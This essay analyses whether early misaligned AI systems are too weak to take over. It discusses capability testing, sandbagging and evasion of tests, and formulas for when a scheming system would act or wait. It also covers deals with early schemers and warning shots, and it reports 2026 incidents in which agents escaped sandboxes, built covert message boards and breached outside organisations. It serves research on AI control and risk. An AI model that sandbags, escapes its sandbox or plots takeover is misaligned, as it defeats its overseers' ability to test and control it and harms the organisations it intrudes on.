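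In an argument from inability, the developer lists the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, works out what skills and access each would require, and shows by testing that the system lacks at least one requirement for each. The developer also has to leave a margin for error, because users may get better performance from the system than the testers did.

For example, a developer might identify only one route to takeover, which requires the model to escape, and show that its model fails to escape even when testers give it helpful tools and many attempts. The case covers only that model with those tools and permissions. If the developer later gives the model the administrator's password, the test results no longer support the conclusion that it is too weak to take over.

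This argument's great advantage over the other three is that it doesn't depend on what the system wants. Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals reliably, but its failure to break into a computer is easy to observe. The system's weakness therefore protects people even if the developer is completely wrong about alignment. This is also the only one of the four arguments that needs no further safeguards, so a developer has good reason to rely on it while it holds.

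### Why inability expires

The argument depends on early systems being weak, and developers are working hard to make systems more capable. They want systems that can plan over longer periods and use more tools. A system that can do a wide range of useful work will have many of the skills that a harmful plan requires.

An example with invented numbers shows how briefly the argument can hold. Suppose a developer will accept up to a 5% chance that an attempt would succeed, which corresponds to a margin of about −510 on the chess scale. Tests put its current model at −800, and each monthly update adds 50 points, so the argument holds for nearly six months. If the tests understate the model's ability by 200 points, the true margin is −600. That is still within the developer's limit on the first day, but the argument fails in under two months.

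People can also make a model more capable without retraining it, by giving it a better "scaffold", a program that helps it use tools and divide up its work. The AI Security Institute found that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised models' average success rate on a well-known set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with basic software. A model may therefore be noticeably more capable a few months after its developer tests it.

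The Institute estimated that freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. When a private model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, its developer can add monitoring and other controls, but a few months later somebody may be running an equally capable model without them. The Institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. If they don't, the world can no longer rely on AI systems being too weak to win once the downloadable models catch up, whatever the leading companies have done.

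But no replacement is clearly ready. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the use of AI to build more advanced AI. It warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Institute thought progress could speed up considerably in 2027 but admitted that it didn't know when or by how much, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. Shortages of computing power and training data might slow progress, as might current models' inability to interpret ambiguous results. Many of the Institute's figures came from the developers themselves.

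The heads of two leading companies seem to share the worry. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They want safeguards in place before systems cross each new threshold. Such limits would be close to a cap on the capability margin, and would keep the argument from inability true for longer. On the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the US government halt work on any model that had become too powerful to contain easily.

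Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making its successors more capable, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. A delay like this keeps the argument from inability valid for about that much longer. The extra time is useful if the developer spends it on security and alignment, as Anthropic says it will, but the argument will still eventually stop holding.

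### Harm without victory

Even if the argument is right and no current system could take over, one could still do terrible things. Failures like those of 2026 have so far happened in computer networks, but Russell expects them to be just as possible in financial markets. In November, Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped with a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, which forced services offline. A misaligned system might carry out such an attack on its own, and it wouldn't need a plan for ruling the country afterwards.

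Biology is the most worrying case. In an AI Security Institute study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet. Bengio's group thought that practical obstacles might still hold back people who tried to turn a plan into a weapon, though they found it difficult to tell how much. An AI system would also be unable to do the physical work itself.

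Defenders of the too-weak argument can fairly reply that they were only talking about takeover. But a system that cannot take over may still be unsafe to deploy, so a developer who argues that a system is safe because it is too weak has to repeat the argument for each kind of catastrophe.

### Surviving until the odds improve

The argument also considers the system's strength at deployment, but takeover depends on the largest margin it reaches later. A weak system that nobody can remove might have years to become stronger. Zhou and Freeman think that a model spreading across cheap devices would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central point to switch off, and that the number of copies might double within days.

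More copies would not make the model any smarter, though. Its opponents would keep adopting newer AI systems, so a model that escaped in 2026 and hid until 2029 might well be weaker relative to them than when it escaped. It could try to keep up by downloading better models as people released them, but it would then have its own alignment problem, since those models might not share its goals.

A misaligned system that stays in its job has better prospects. It doesn't need to hide the computers it runs on, and people may give it more access every year. The AI Security Institute studied over 1,000 publicly listed interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let AI systems carry out transactions as well as read information.

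A misaligned system that is too weak to win might also pass its goals on to a stronger successor. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the work on 26% of the company's AI research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

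A weak system would find it hard to give another model particular goals. It would have to know how to produce them, which its own developers can't yet do reliably, and hide the changes from everyone who tests the result. Anthropic has also not found any case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself. It seems more plausible that a successor trained partly on an older model's work would pick up some of its faults by accident.

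### Adding up many weak systems

A weak AI system rarely works alone. About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. OpenAI's researchers each direct nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for every day they work, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. A test of one copy can't show what so many agents could do if a large share of them turned against the company using them.

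Having many copies helps much less if they can't coordinate. Agents on separate jobs would need to find one another, agree on a plan and communicate without alerting the monitors, and a copy that reported the others could end the attempt. The copies also share their weaknesses, so if one can't keep its access to a new machine, running 30,000 of them may only trigger more alerts.

These limits matter least for work that is easy to divide among agents, such as searching a company's software for a way in. Developers who rely on their systems being too weak to win should therefore test groups of agents as large as the ones they intend to run, and let the agents communicate, even though this is more expensive than testing one agent.

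### When tests understate ability

The argument that early misaligned systems are too weak to win depends on accurate measurements of their capabilities. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities. Testers have limited time and may not find the best tools or instructions for a model, while thousands of users will keep looking for them after release.

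Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. RepliBench and Anthropic's experiments both use simplified settings, where a model may succeed at tasks it would fail in the real world. The Institute evidently thought overstatement was the bigger problem for the models of 2025, since it expected them to fail outside the laboratory despite scores above 60%.

Misaligned systems could also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The Institute found that models can do this subtly when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed that they were in a test and behaved differently. The search relied mainly on what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that did not write out its reasoning. The Institute's detection methods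 became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model doing a more complex task, partly because a deliberate failure looks much like an ordinary mistake.

Pretending to be weak is far easier than taking over the world. A misaligned system could therefore become able to fool the tests long before it had any chance of winning, and its developer would keep relying on the argument from inability after it had stopped being true. The developer can reduce this danger by training a copy to do well on the dangerous tasks, since a model that is holding back may then reveal what it can do. Testing also has to begin before the model starts work inside the company. Developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them, so outside testers may learn what a model can do long after the company starts using it.

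## Whether a system unsure of winning would act or wait

A misaligned system that hides its ability from testers still has to choose when to use it. If it makes a bid for power and fails, its developer will probably retrain it or switch it off, but if it never tries, it gets only what people choose to give it. Two systems with the same capability margin could behave differently if one has much more to lose than the other.

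### What the system has to weigh up

Carlsmith has a framework for this choice. It covers systems that make plans, stick to them, and consider takeover as one of their options. Such a system must also care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. If its only concern is to fetch somebody a coffee in the next five minutes, and it can't conquer the world in five minutes, then conquering the world won't help. Carlsmith assumes that the system chooses more or less rationally and judges its chances fairly well. Five things then determine whether it tries to take over:

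- **Satisfaction without takeover** is how much the system values its best peaceful option.
- **Ambition** is how much it values the world it would control after winning. A king might like to be given a flourishing neighbouring country but have no use for the same country after a nuclear war. A system that needed other AI systems as allies would also have to share the prize.
- **Inhibition** is how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. Plenty of people would like the money in a bank but would not steal it.
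- **Chance of success** is the system's own estimate of how likely its best plan is to work.
- **Aversion to failure** is how bad it would be, from the system's point of view, to try and lose.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk, which he finds in Bostrom's book and much of Yudkowsky's writing, can leave out most of this list only because it assumes that takeover would be very easy and possible by many routes. If success is almost certain, aversion to failure hardly matters. If there are many routes, the system can look for one that avoids whatever it objects to. For example, a system that refuses to kill might be willing to design another system that kills. And if takeover takes almost no effort, even the slightest ambition is enough. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip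 exists.

That example depends on takeover carrying almost no risk. Suppose the system is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and people would destroy the paperclip if a takeover failed. An attempt with a 1% chance of failure would reduce the chance of having a paperclip from 99.9% to 99%, so the system should not attempt it.

A system may also want several things at once. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also wants one paperclip to exist. Taking over the world would make the paperclip a little more certain, but it would take a month of hacking and building, and time with their family would probably matter more to them.

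Inhibitions also become more useful when a system has fewer routes to takeover. If it could take over only by lying to people and breaking into data centres, a strong aversion to lying might be enough to stop it. Carlsmith thinks that fairly crude training, such as penalising obvious bad behaviour, could sometimes produce such an aversion. But the same training could also teach a system to lie only when nobody can check, so it isn't a reliable safeguard.

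None of this makes a vastly superior system safe. Carlsmith agrees that the situation would be extremely frightening if a system could easily take over by many routes. But he says the argument doesn't automatically carry over to weaker systems, whose goals have to be examined in more detail.

### The condition for acting

A simple formula combines these considerations. Let V be the value of a successful takeover to the system, F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of its best peaceful option. If the system thinks it has a probability p of success, an attempt is worth pV + (1 − p)F on average. Provided that V is greater than F, the attempt is worth more than B when

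p > (B − F)/(V − F).

Suppose success is worth 100 to a system, failure 0 and the peaceful option 20. The system acts if it thinks its chance of success is above 20/100, or 0.2. If failure is instead worth −40 and the peaceful option 60, the threshold rises to 100/140, or about 0.71. On the chess scale, the first system would act once it was less than about 240 points behind the defending side, while the second would wait until it was about 160 points ahead.

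Inhibitions lower both V and F. If the first system subtracts 30 for the lies it would have to tell, whether it wins or loses, V falls to 70 and F to −30, and its threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If it subtracts 80, the threshold is 1, and the system won't act however strong it becomes.

At the other extreme, a system would act on any chance of success if failure and the peaceful option were both worth nothing to it. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) imagines a system that takes a million-to-one chance because the prize is a galaxy. He doubts that anyone will build such a fanatical system, but thinks milder versions of the same reasoning might appear in many kinds of system.

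Because p is the system's own estimate of its chance of winning, a system with a threshold of 0.2 will act if it puts that chance at 0.3, even if the true chance is 0.001.

### The value of waiting

A weak system can also wait until it is stronger. Suppose its chance of success is 0.1 now and will be 0.8 later, and let s be the chance that nobody replaces it in the meantime. If failure, replacement and the peaceful option are all worth nothing to the system, acting now is worth 0.1V and waiting is worth s × 0.8V. Waiting is better when

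s > 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

The system should therefore wait even if it has only a one-in-seven chance of not being replaced in the meantime. How long it can wait depends on how often developers replace their models. Its probability of surviving stays above 0.125 for 19 months if the chance of replacement is 10% each month, but for only five months if that chance is 30%.

Developers often replace models, and they may change a model's goals during training. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that waiting might therefore be risky for a misaligned system, and that if the system realises this, takeover attempts may come from earlier and weaker systems than people expect.

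Replacement might not be worthless to the system, though. If it values the world its successors would create at 10 on a scale where its own victory is worth 100, waiting wins in the example above for any s greater than zero. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes three ways in which a successor might further an earlier system's goals:

- The successor might happen to have similar goals. This is unlikely if training can produce many different goals that all lead to good performance, and it is no help to a system that mainly cares about itself.
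- The successor might win and then reward the earlier system for its help. But the two can't agree on this in advance, because the successor doesn't exist yet.
- The earlier system might secretly shape the successor's goals, which even its developer can't do reliably.

Redwood adds that developers could vary the training data between generations to make shared goals less likely. This would make it harder for one generation to prepare the way for the next. It would also make replacement worse for a weak misaligned system, giving it more reason to gamble on a takeover. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* treats this as grounds for slight optimism, since such a gamble would probably fail.

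### Whether the first attempt would succeed

Kokotajlo thinks it is plausible that the first real attempt at takeover will succeed. He distinguishes three kinds of competence: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one could take over now. If all three improve gradually, but competence at deception and at knowing one's chances arrives first, weak systems would know that they were weak and hide their intentions. The first system to attempt takeover would then have good reason to expect to win.

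He compares this to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. Sensible mutineers keep quiet until enough of the crew are on their side. The captain may therefore see no failed mutinies before the successful one, even if discontent has been growing slowly for months and no one has suddenly become more capable.

The researcher he was debating agreed that people might see a successful takeover without first seeing a failed one. The researcher assumed that progress would be gradual and that misalignment would still be unsolved when systems became able to do this kind of damage. On those assumptions, the researcher gave a 20% chance that people would see an AI system try to take over the world and fail, and a 60% chance of a lesser disaster, such as a system blowing up a building after hiding its plans from everyone. One would expect such a gap given the condition for acting, because smaller aims need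 less capability and some systems may think they can get away with them.

titotal makes the opposite prediction, that faulty systems will attack too early and ruin the plans of the cleverer ones. He supports it with a toy simulation. A thousand AI systems are secretly plotting, and each has to estimate how many years of preparation will give it an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years. The estimates are right on average and have a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of them fall between eight and twelve. But the first attack comes from the system with the lowest estimate, typically after about 3.8 years.

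With ten systems plotting independently, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years. If each system is equally likely to guess too low or too high, the chance that none guesses too low is one in 1,024 for ten systems and one in eight for three. Kokotajlo's prediction is therefore much more plausible when very few systems are plotting independently.

Copies of one model that all make the same estimate count as a single plotter. titotal would count successive versions of a model separately, which seems reasonable if training changes their judgement, but a handful of leading developers would still produce dozens of plotters at most. His simulation also measures how early an attack is, but not how likely it is to succeed. A system that attacks after 7.5 years instead of ten might still have quite a good chance.

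In a second simulation, developers release new models over five years. The preparation time a model needs falls from ten years to one, and the models' estimates of that time become more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years, from a system whose estimate is 7.6 years too low. The earliest models have the least accurate estimates, and they also start before the others.

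This result reversed when titotal spread the releases over 50 years and made the earliest systems need a century of preparation. Even the overconfident systems were still preparing when much better ones arrived and won. When he cut the preparation time to 70 years, the first attack was premature again. He found that the AI systems do best when capabilities improve quickly and the early errors aren't too large. He accepts that his argument would fail if one system went from harmless to able to defeat the rest of the world almost at once. Rapid progress could therefore deprive people of the clumsy early attempts he expects.

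Both predictions depend on which skills come first. AI systems get a lot of feedback on whether a program runs, but none on whether they could defeat a government. The post *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* predicts that early systems will judge their chances well where they can test their predictions, but not in new kinds of conflict with humans. It offers a guess of over 10% for the chance that an early system makes roughly this kind of mistake. A reply questions whether a system that intelligent would make so large an error.

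One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* expected some systems to break out early and others to wait too long, whether or not it was rational. Another thought that a system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally, but that reckless systems would probably appear first.

titotal's argument is the stronger one for a world with many different systems, at least some of them bad at judging themselves, because it takes only one fool to attack early. Kokotajlo's is stronger if a few developers produce all the capable systems and those systems learn caution before they learn much else. A threat of replacement favours titotal, since even a system that judges its chances perfectly may decide to gamble if it won't be around later. Such a gamble would help the defending side only if people noticed it and responded well.

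### Lawful ways to get what it wants

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks that people who worry about takeover neglect the peaceful option. A system that wants paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and buy an enormous number of them with its wages. War is expensive and wasteful by comparison. Everyone whose plans a violent takeover would disrupt has a reason to resist it, including other misaligned AI systems, and someone might discover the plot before the takeover began. Barnett thinks that even powerful agents that don't share human values usually do better through trade and compromise.

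He also doubts that a future war would pit all humans against all AI systems. Coalitions that each include humans and AI systems might fight each other, which would be terrible but would not be an AI takeover in the usual sense.

Barnett argues that if agents with different values always had good reason to seize power from one another, there should have been far more attempts in history. He points out that he doesn't fully share the values of most other people on Earth, and they haven't violently overthrown him. This is a good objection to the claim that different values are enough to cause a war. But people are fairly equal in ability, can't copy themselves, and mostly live under laws that protect them. In the formula, this gives them a low p and a high B, while a misaligned system might have neither a low p nor a high B.

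One critic replied with the example of the Neanderthals. Modern humans also risked losses if they fought Neanderthals, could have traded with them instead, and had no single leader. The Neanderthals still died out, which the critic attributed largely to human activity. A group can lose everything to a more capable one without a planned war of conquest.

Another reply was that a peaceful takeover would not reassure anyone who objects to takeover itself. If AI systems legally acquired almost all the world's wealth, they might later use their influence to reduce human rights and then the human population, until the few people left lived in something like a nature reserve. Barnett agrees that the future needs shaping, but he isn't very worried about a transfer of power that involves no cheating or killing. He imagines robots with the same feelings and behaviour as humans, and sees no reason to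 stop them from getting rich lawfully. His critic accepted that, but answered that people who create new minds are responsible for what those minds are like, much as they would be if they were creating babies they knew would one day be very influential.

Barnett's argument depends on AI systems having a peaceful option, but they can't currently own property or enforce a contract. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, says of an agent in this position, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." He would give AI systems some of the private rights that companies have, whether or not the systems are conscious.

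### Deals with systems that can't yet win

Developers could raise B without waiting for the law to change, by offering to pay a misaligned system for its cooperation. In June 2025 Redwood Research proposed doing this with *early schemers*, which are systems that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Redwood gives the example of a hypothetical system in 2028 that wants power, knows it can't get it, and secretly sabotages safety research while it waits. Nobody finds out, and its successor takes over. Redwood thinks a deal with the first system could have prevented this.

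The developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. In return, the system would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage, and report any security flaws it knew about. The foundation would probably hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept the agreement. The system could then spend the money as it liked, as long as it did no harm.

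An offer has to be worth more to the system than its best alternative, which may be waiting. Suppose success is worth 100 to the system with a 0.1 chance of winning now and a 0.8 chance later. If it has an even chance of surviving until later, waiting is worth 40, so the offer has to be worth more than 40. If it has only a 5% chance of surviving, waiting is worth 4 and acting now is worth 10, so an offer worth 11 would be enough. The threat of replacement might push a weak system into a desperate gamble, but it also means the system would accept a smaller offer.

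The system also has to believe the offer. Redwood considers this the main obstacle, because developers can control almost everything a model sees and can erase its memory of a negotiation. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood, shows how quickly distrust increases the offer needed. Suppose people sincerely offer a group of AI systems half of all future resources. There might be a 50% chance that people would keep the promise, and the systems might halve that estimate because they couldn't be sure of the evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of the future to them, just enough to deter an attempt with a 10% chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about offering so much. He is more hopeful about systems that have different goals and struggle to cooperate with one another, since people could compete for their help on fairly equal terms.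 He roughly estimates that a company that set aside 10% of its shares for such payments might reduce the risk of takeover by about 1% of its original level.

These calculations assume that the system wants as many resources as possible. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, recommends training AI systems to get less and less satisfaction from each extra dollar. In its main example, the value a system gets from w dollars is

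u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The first few hundred dollars are worth a lot to this system, and its utility can never exceed 1, even if it owns the universe. Suppose it has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, gets nothing if it fails, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, and cooperating for x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × u(x), where u(x) is the utility of x dollars. Cooperating is better once x reaches about $394. If the system discounts future income by 10% a year, that equals a wage of roughly ten cents a day.

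Even a system 10,000 times less cautious than the developer intended would want about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which could be a bargain for the work of a very capable system. But the method works only while the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that an extremely powerful system might be too confident of winning to accept any deal, and expresses the hope that earlier systems will help people prepare for it.

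It is far from clear that training could reliably produce this attitude. A commenter on the EA Forum thread *Risk averse AIs* found it odd to suppose that developers could teach a system caution about resources but not to want the right things. The paper replies that caution is a broad target that is easy to reward correctly. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the paper, reported in a LessWrong thread of the same name that small models trained on low-stakes choices carried their caution over to high-stakes ones well but far from perfectly. A system that was already scheming might also fake its caution during training.

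Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, raised a different problem in the same thread. Cautious systems might do nothing, or just accept payments, until later systems took over. He thought a failed takeover attempt would be much stronger evidence of danger than anything a system revealed in a deal, so systems that take chances might have some benefit. Thornley replied that a system would probably need at least a 1% chance of success before it tried, which is a large risk to run for the sake of evidence. Greenblatt still guessed that cautious systems would be preferable overall, perhaps with bolder ones for experiments.

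There is little evidence yet about how AI systems respond to offers. Greenblatt and Anthropic's Kyle Fish gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. It accepted over 75% of the time, according to Transformer, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections on to Fish. The experiment suggests that some models will accept a genuine offer to hear their objections, but it reveals much less about what would persuade a system that wanted power.

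Badly designed payments could even encourage scheming. If a developer offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past misbehaviour, a system might misbehave, keep the proof and sell it. A system that confesses also risks being retrained or kept out of use, and the payment has to make up for that risk.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests starting with deals that both sides can check quickly. For example, a system could reveal a hidden flaw in a program today and receive a payment that nobody can take back. A promise never to attempt a takeover is much harder to check, and a system that behaves as if it has different goals in different conversations might make the promise in one and break it in another. The post also warns that the opportunity for deals could be short. A developer that can fully control a system has no need to pay it for good behaviour,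 and once the system is confident of winning, the developer may have nothing big enough to offer. If AI improves very quickly, there may be hardly any time between these two stages.

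## Whether failed attempts lead to stronger defences

A misaligned system's failed takeover attempt could leave the world safer than before. People who study AI risk call such an event a *warning shot*, meaning a visible failure or failed attempt by an AI system that could prompt stronger precautions. If people take those precautions, later systems face a stronger defending side and so have a smaller capability margin than they would otherwise have had.

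A failed attempt leads to stronger defences only if somebody notices it, people work out what went wrong, they act before a more dangerous system comes along, and their measures also work against that system. If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, all four are met for only about 24% of failures.

An example with invented numbers shows how much learning from failures matters. If people learn nothing and ten independent takeover attempts each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If every failure leads to defences that halve the next attempt's chance, the total falls to about 4%. If only 24% of failures lead to such defences, it is about 11%.

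### What people expect of warning shots

Some people in AI safety expect governments and companies to become more cautious if an AI system's failed attempt becomes public. Governments rarely act on dangers that nobody has seen. Visible failures may also be more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. Today's systems are very good at some things and poor at others, so one of them might make an attempt without having all the abilities it needs to succeed.

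Anthropic's Dario Amodei once said that much stronger regulation would depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger. By November 2026, he wanted the US government to be able to halt work on some models. People who think warning shots lead to stronger defences would expect such a change, though it's hard to tell how much the year's incidents contributed to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that institutions will respond well to warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first. Any warning would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a plague, for example, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed a better AI to defend against plagues.

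They also point to COVID-19. Scientists still argue about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Research that makes viruses more dangerous largely continued, though that possibility alone might have been expected to end it. They still think a strong response is possible. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials had already wanted to. On this view, the response to a shock depends heavily on what somebody had prepared beforehand.

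Aviation is a more encouraging case, because investigators study every crash in detail and fatal accidents in the United States are now extremely rare. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this example themselves, but they think AI is different because nobody understands the inside of a model as engineers understand an aeroplane. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Their disagreement with the optimists is therefore partly about whether people *can* learn from AI failures, not just whether they will want to.

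Some people who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development judge a potential warning shot by whether it is likely to happen, would come early enough, and would lead to effective action. The last condition is the most demanding, because the event has to be shocking, sudden and surprising, and people have to blame AI for it and want less AI afterwards. It also helps if somebody has a suitable policy ready.

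Most kinds of incident that might prompt stronger defences against AI fall short in some way. An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but people might never learn that AI had played a part. An army that lost to AI-guided drones would probably want its own. Public attention to cyberattacks on essential services varies widely. In 2021 criminals forced a fuel pipeline in the United States to shut down, and the queues at petrol stations made a lasting impression. A 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little impression outside the security profession.

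According to the framework, there may well be no warning shot that prompts an adequate response. That seems too pessimistic if it means one event has to meet every condition, since several smaller events could change policy gradually. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how that might go.

### Three sets of incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents on isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and, on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI linked the attack to its agents nine days later and said so publicly the next day.

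Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The earliest of these tests took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure.

In another breach, in June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened private files containing general data. OpenAI has said it learned of this only in August. It emailed a general address at a government agency on 10 September, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report. The message reached Australia's cybersecurity centre several days later, and the prime minister,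 Anthony Albanese, heard after that. The government learned of the breach at least ten weeks after it happened.

None of these incidents was a takeover attempt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to the test they were taking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Medicare agent was gathering statistics, and Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests that people had set up wrongly. In each case the system overstepped its limits while doing a task people had given it, and no evidence suggests it was aiming for lasting control over anything. The incidents therefore can't show how often a system would attempt a takeover or how likely it would be to succeed.

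These incidents can still show how quickly people notice and respond when AI agents do something forbidden. Some of the results may be too favourable, because many of the July agents left readable notes for one another, and a system planning a takeover would presumably be more careful. But the incidents also look worse than normal use would, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that protect its public products. When OpenAI later repeated the July test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

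### Noticing

An internal OpenAI team watched an agent using the improvised message board in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company connected its agents to the attack in July. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the same activity on 27 June, but staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

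Accounts differ on how OpenAI finally found out about the attack. OpenAI says its investigation began with a security alert on 19 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives an account that may reconcile the two, in which OpenAI's investigators asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack.

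One failure that people notice can expose several that they missed. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it discovered the Medicare breach during a check for misaligned behaviour, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Detection also became faster. According to California's account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI noticed within minutes when another research model got out of its test environment on 20 September.

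Developers can't learn from other companies' failures if they never hear about them, and outsiders still depend on companies to disclose them. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those cases public. No court has tested the claim, and most of the incidents may have harmed nobody.

Australia may make reporting compulsory. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach, but the recommendation on compulsory reporting is only to "consider" it, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for a new regulator and some protection from penalties for companies that report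 promptly. The protection seems sensible, because a company that expects a lawsuit after every disclosure has a reason to disclose less.

### Understanding

OpenAI's first response in July shows that noticing a failure can help very little if defenders don't understand it. On 4 July heavy activity by the agents crashed the software service they were using as a message board. The security team treated this as an ordinary security problem, removed the stolen access and rebuilt the service. This also wiped the message board, which the people in charge didn't know existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

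The company's later, much deeper investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that attempts to probe forbidden parts of their surroundings had become more common during one training run. Impossible tasks also seem to have played a large part. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that couldn't solve a problem kept looking for another way to get the answer.

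This is better than Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the industry would suggest, since it identifies particular faults that a developer can try to correct. It still falls well short of a crash investigation, which might trace a failure to a worn wire. OpenAI can show that cheating became more common while the model was earning rewards for it, but says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July, and can't identify the part of the model that was responsible.

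Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack on the company with commercial AI models, but the models' safety restrictions stopped them from handling the attackers' methods. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, the company tried several commercial models before turning to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. Restrictions meant to keep hacking knowledge from attackers can therefore slow down a victim trying to understand an attack.

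People may also agree about the facts and draw different lessons from them. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and expects similar abilities to spread to other companies' models. Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. If OpenAI is right, the whole industry needs better safeguards, while Bonta's view suggests that a court should start by changing one company. Both explanations could be true, and a government that accepts only one may stop before it has addressed the other.

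A capable misaligned system could stage a failure to mislead people about which defences work, for instance by making a useless safeguard appear to have stopped it.

### Acting in time

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, shutting down the research model that had led the attack and locking away its files. It also paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to release and moved staff to security and alignment. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It had published its account of the attack two days earlier.

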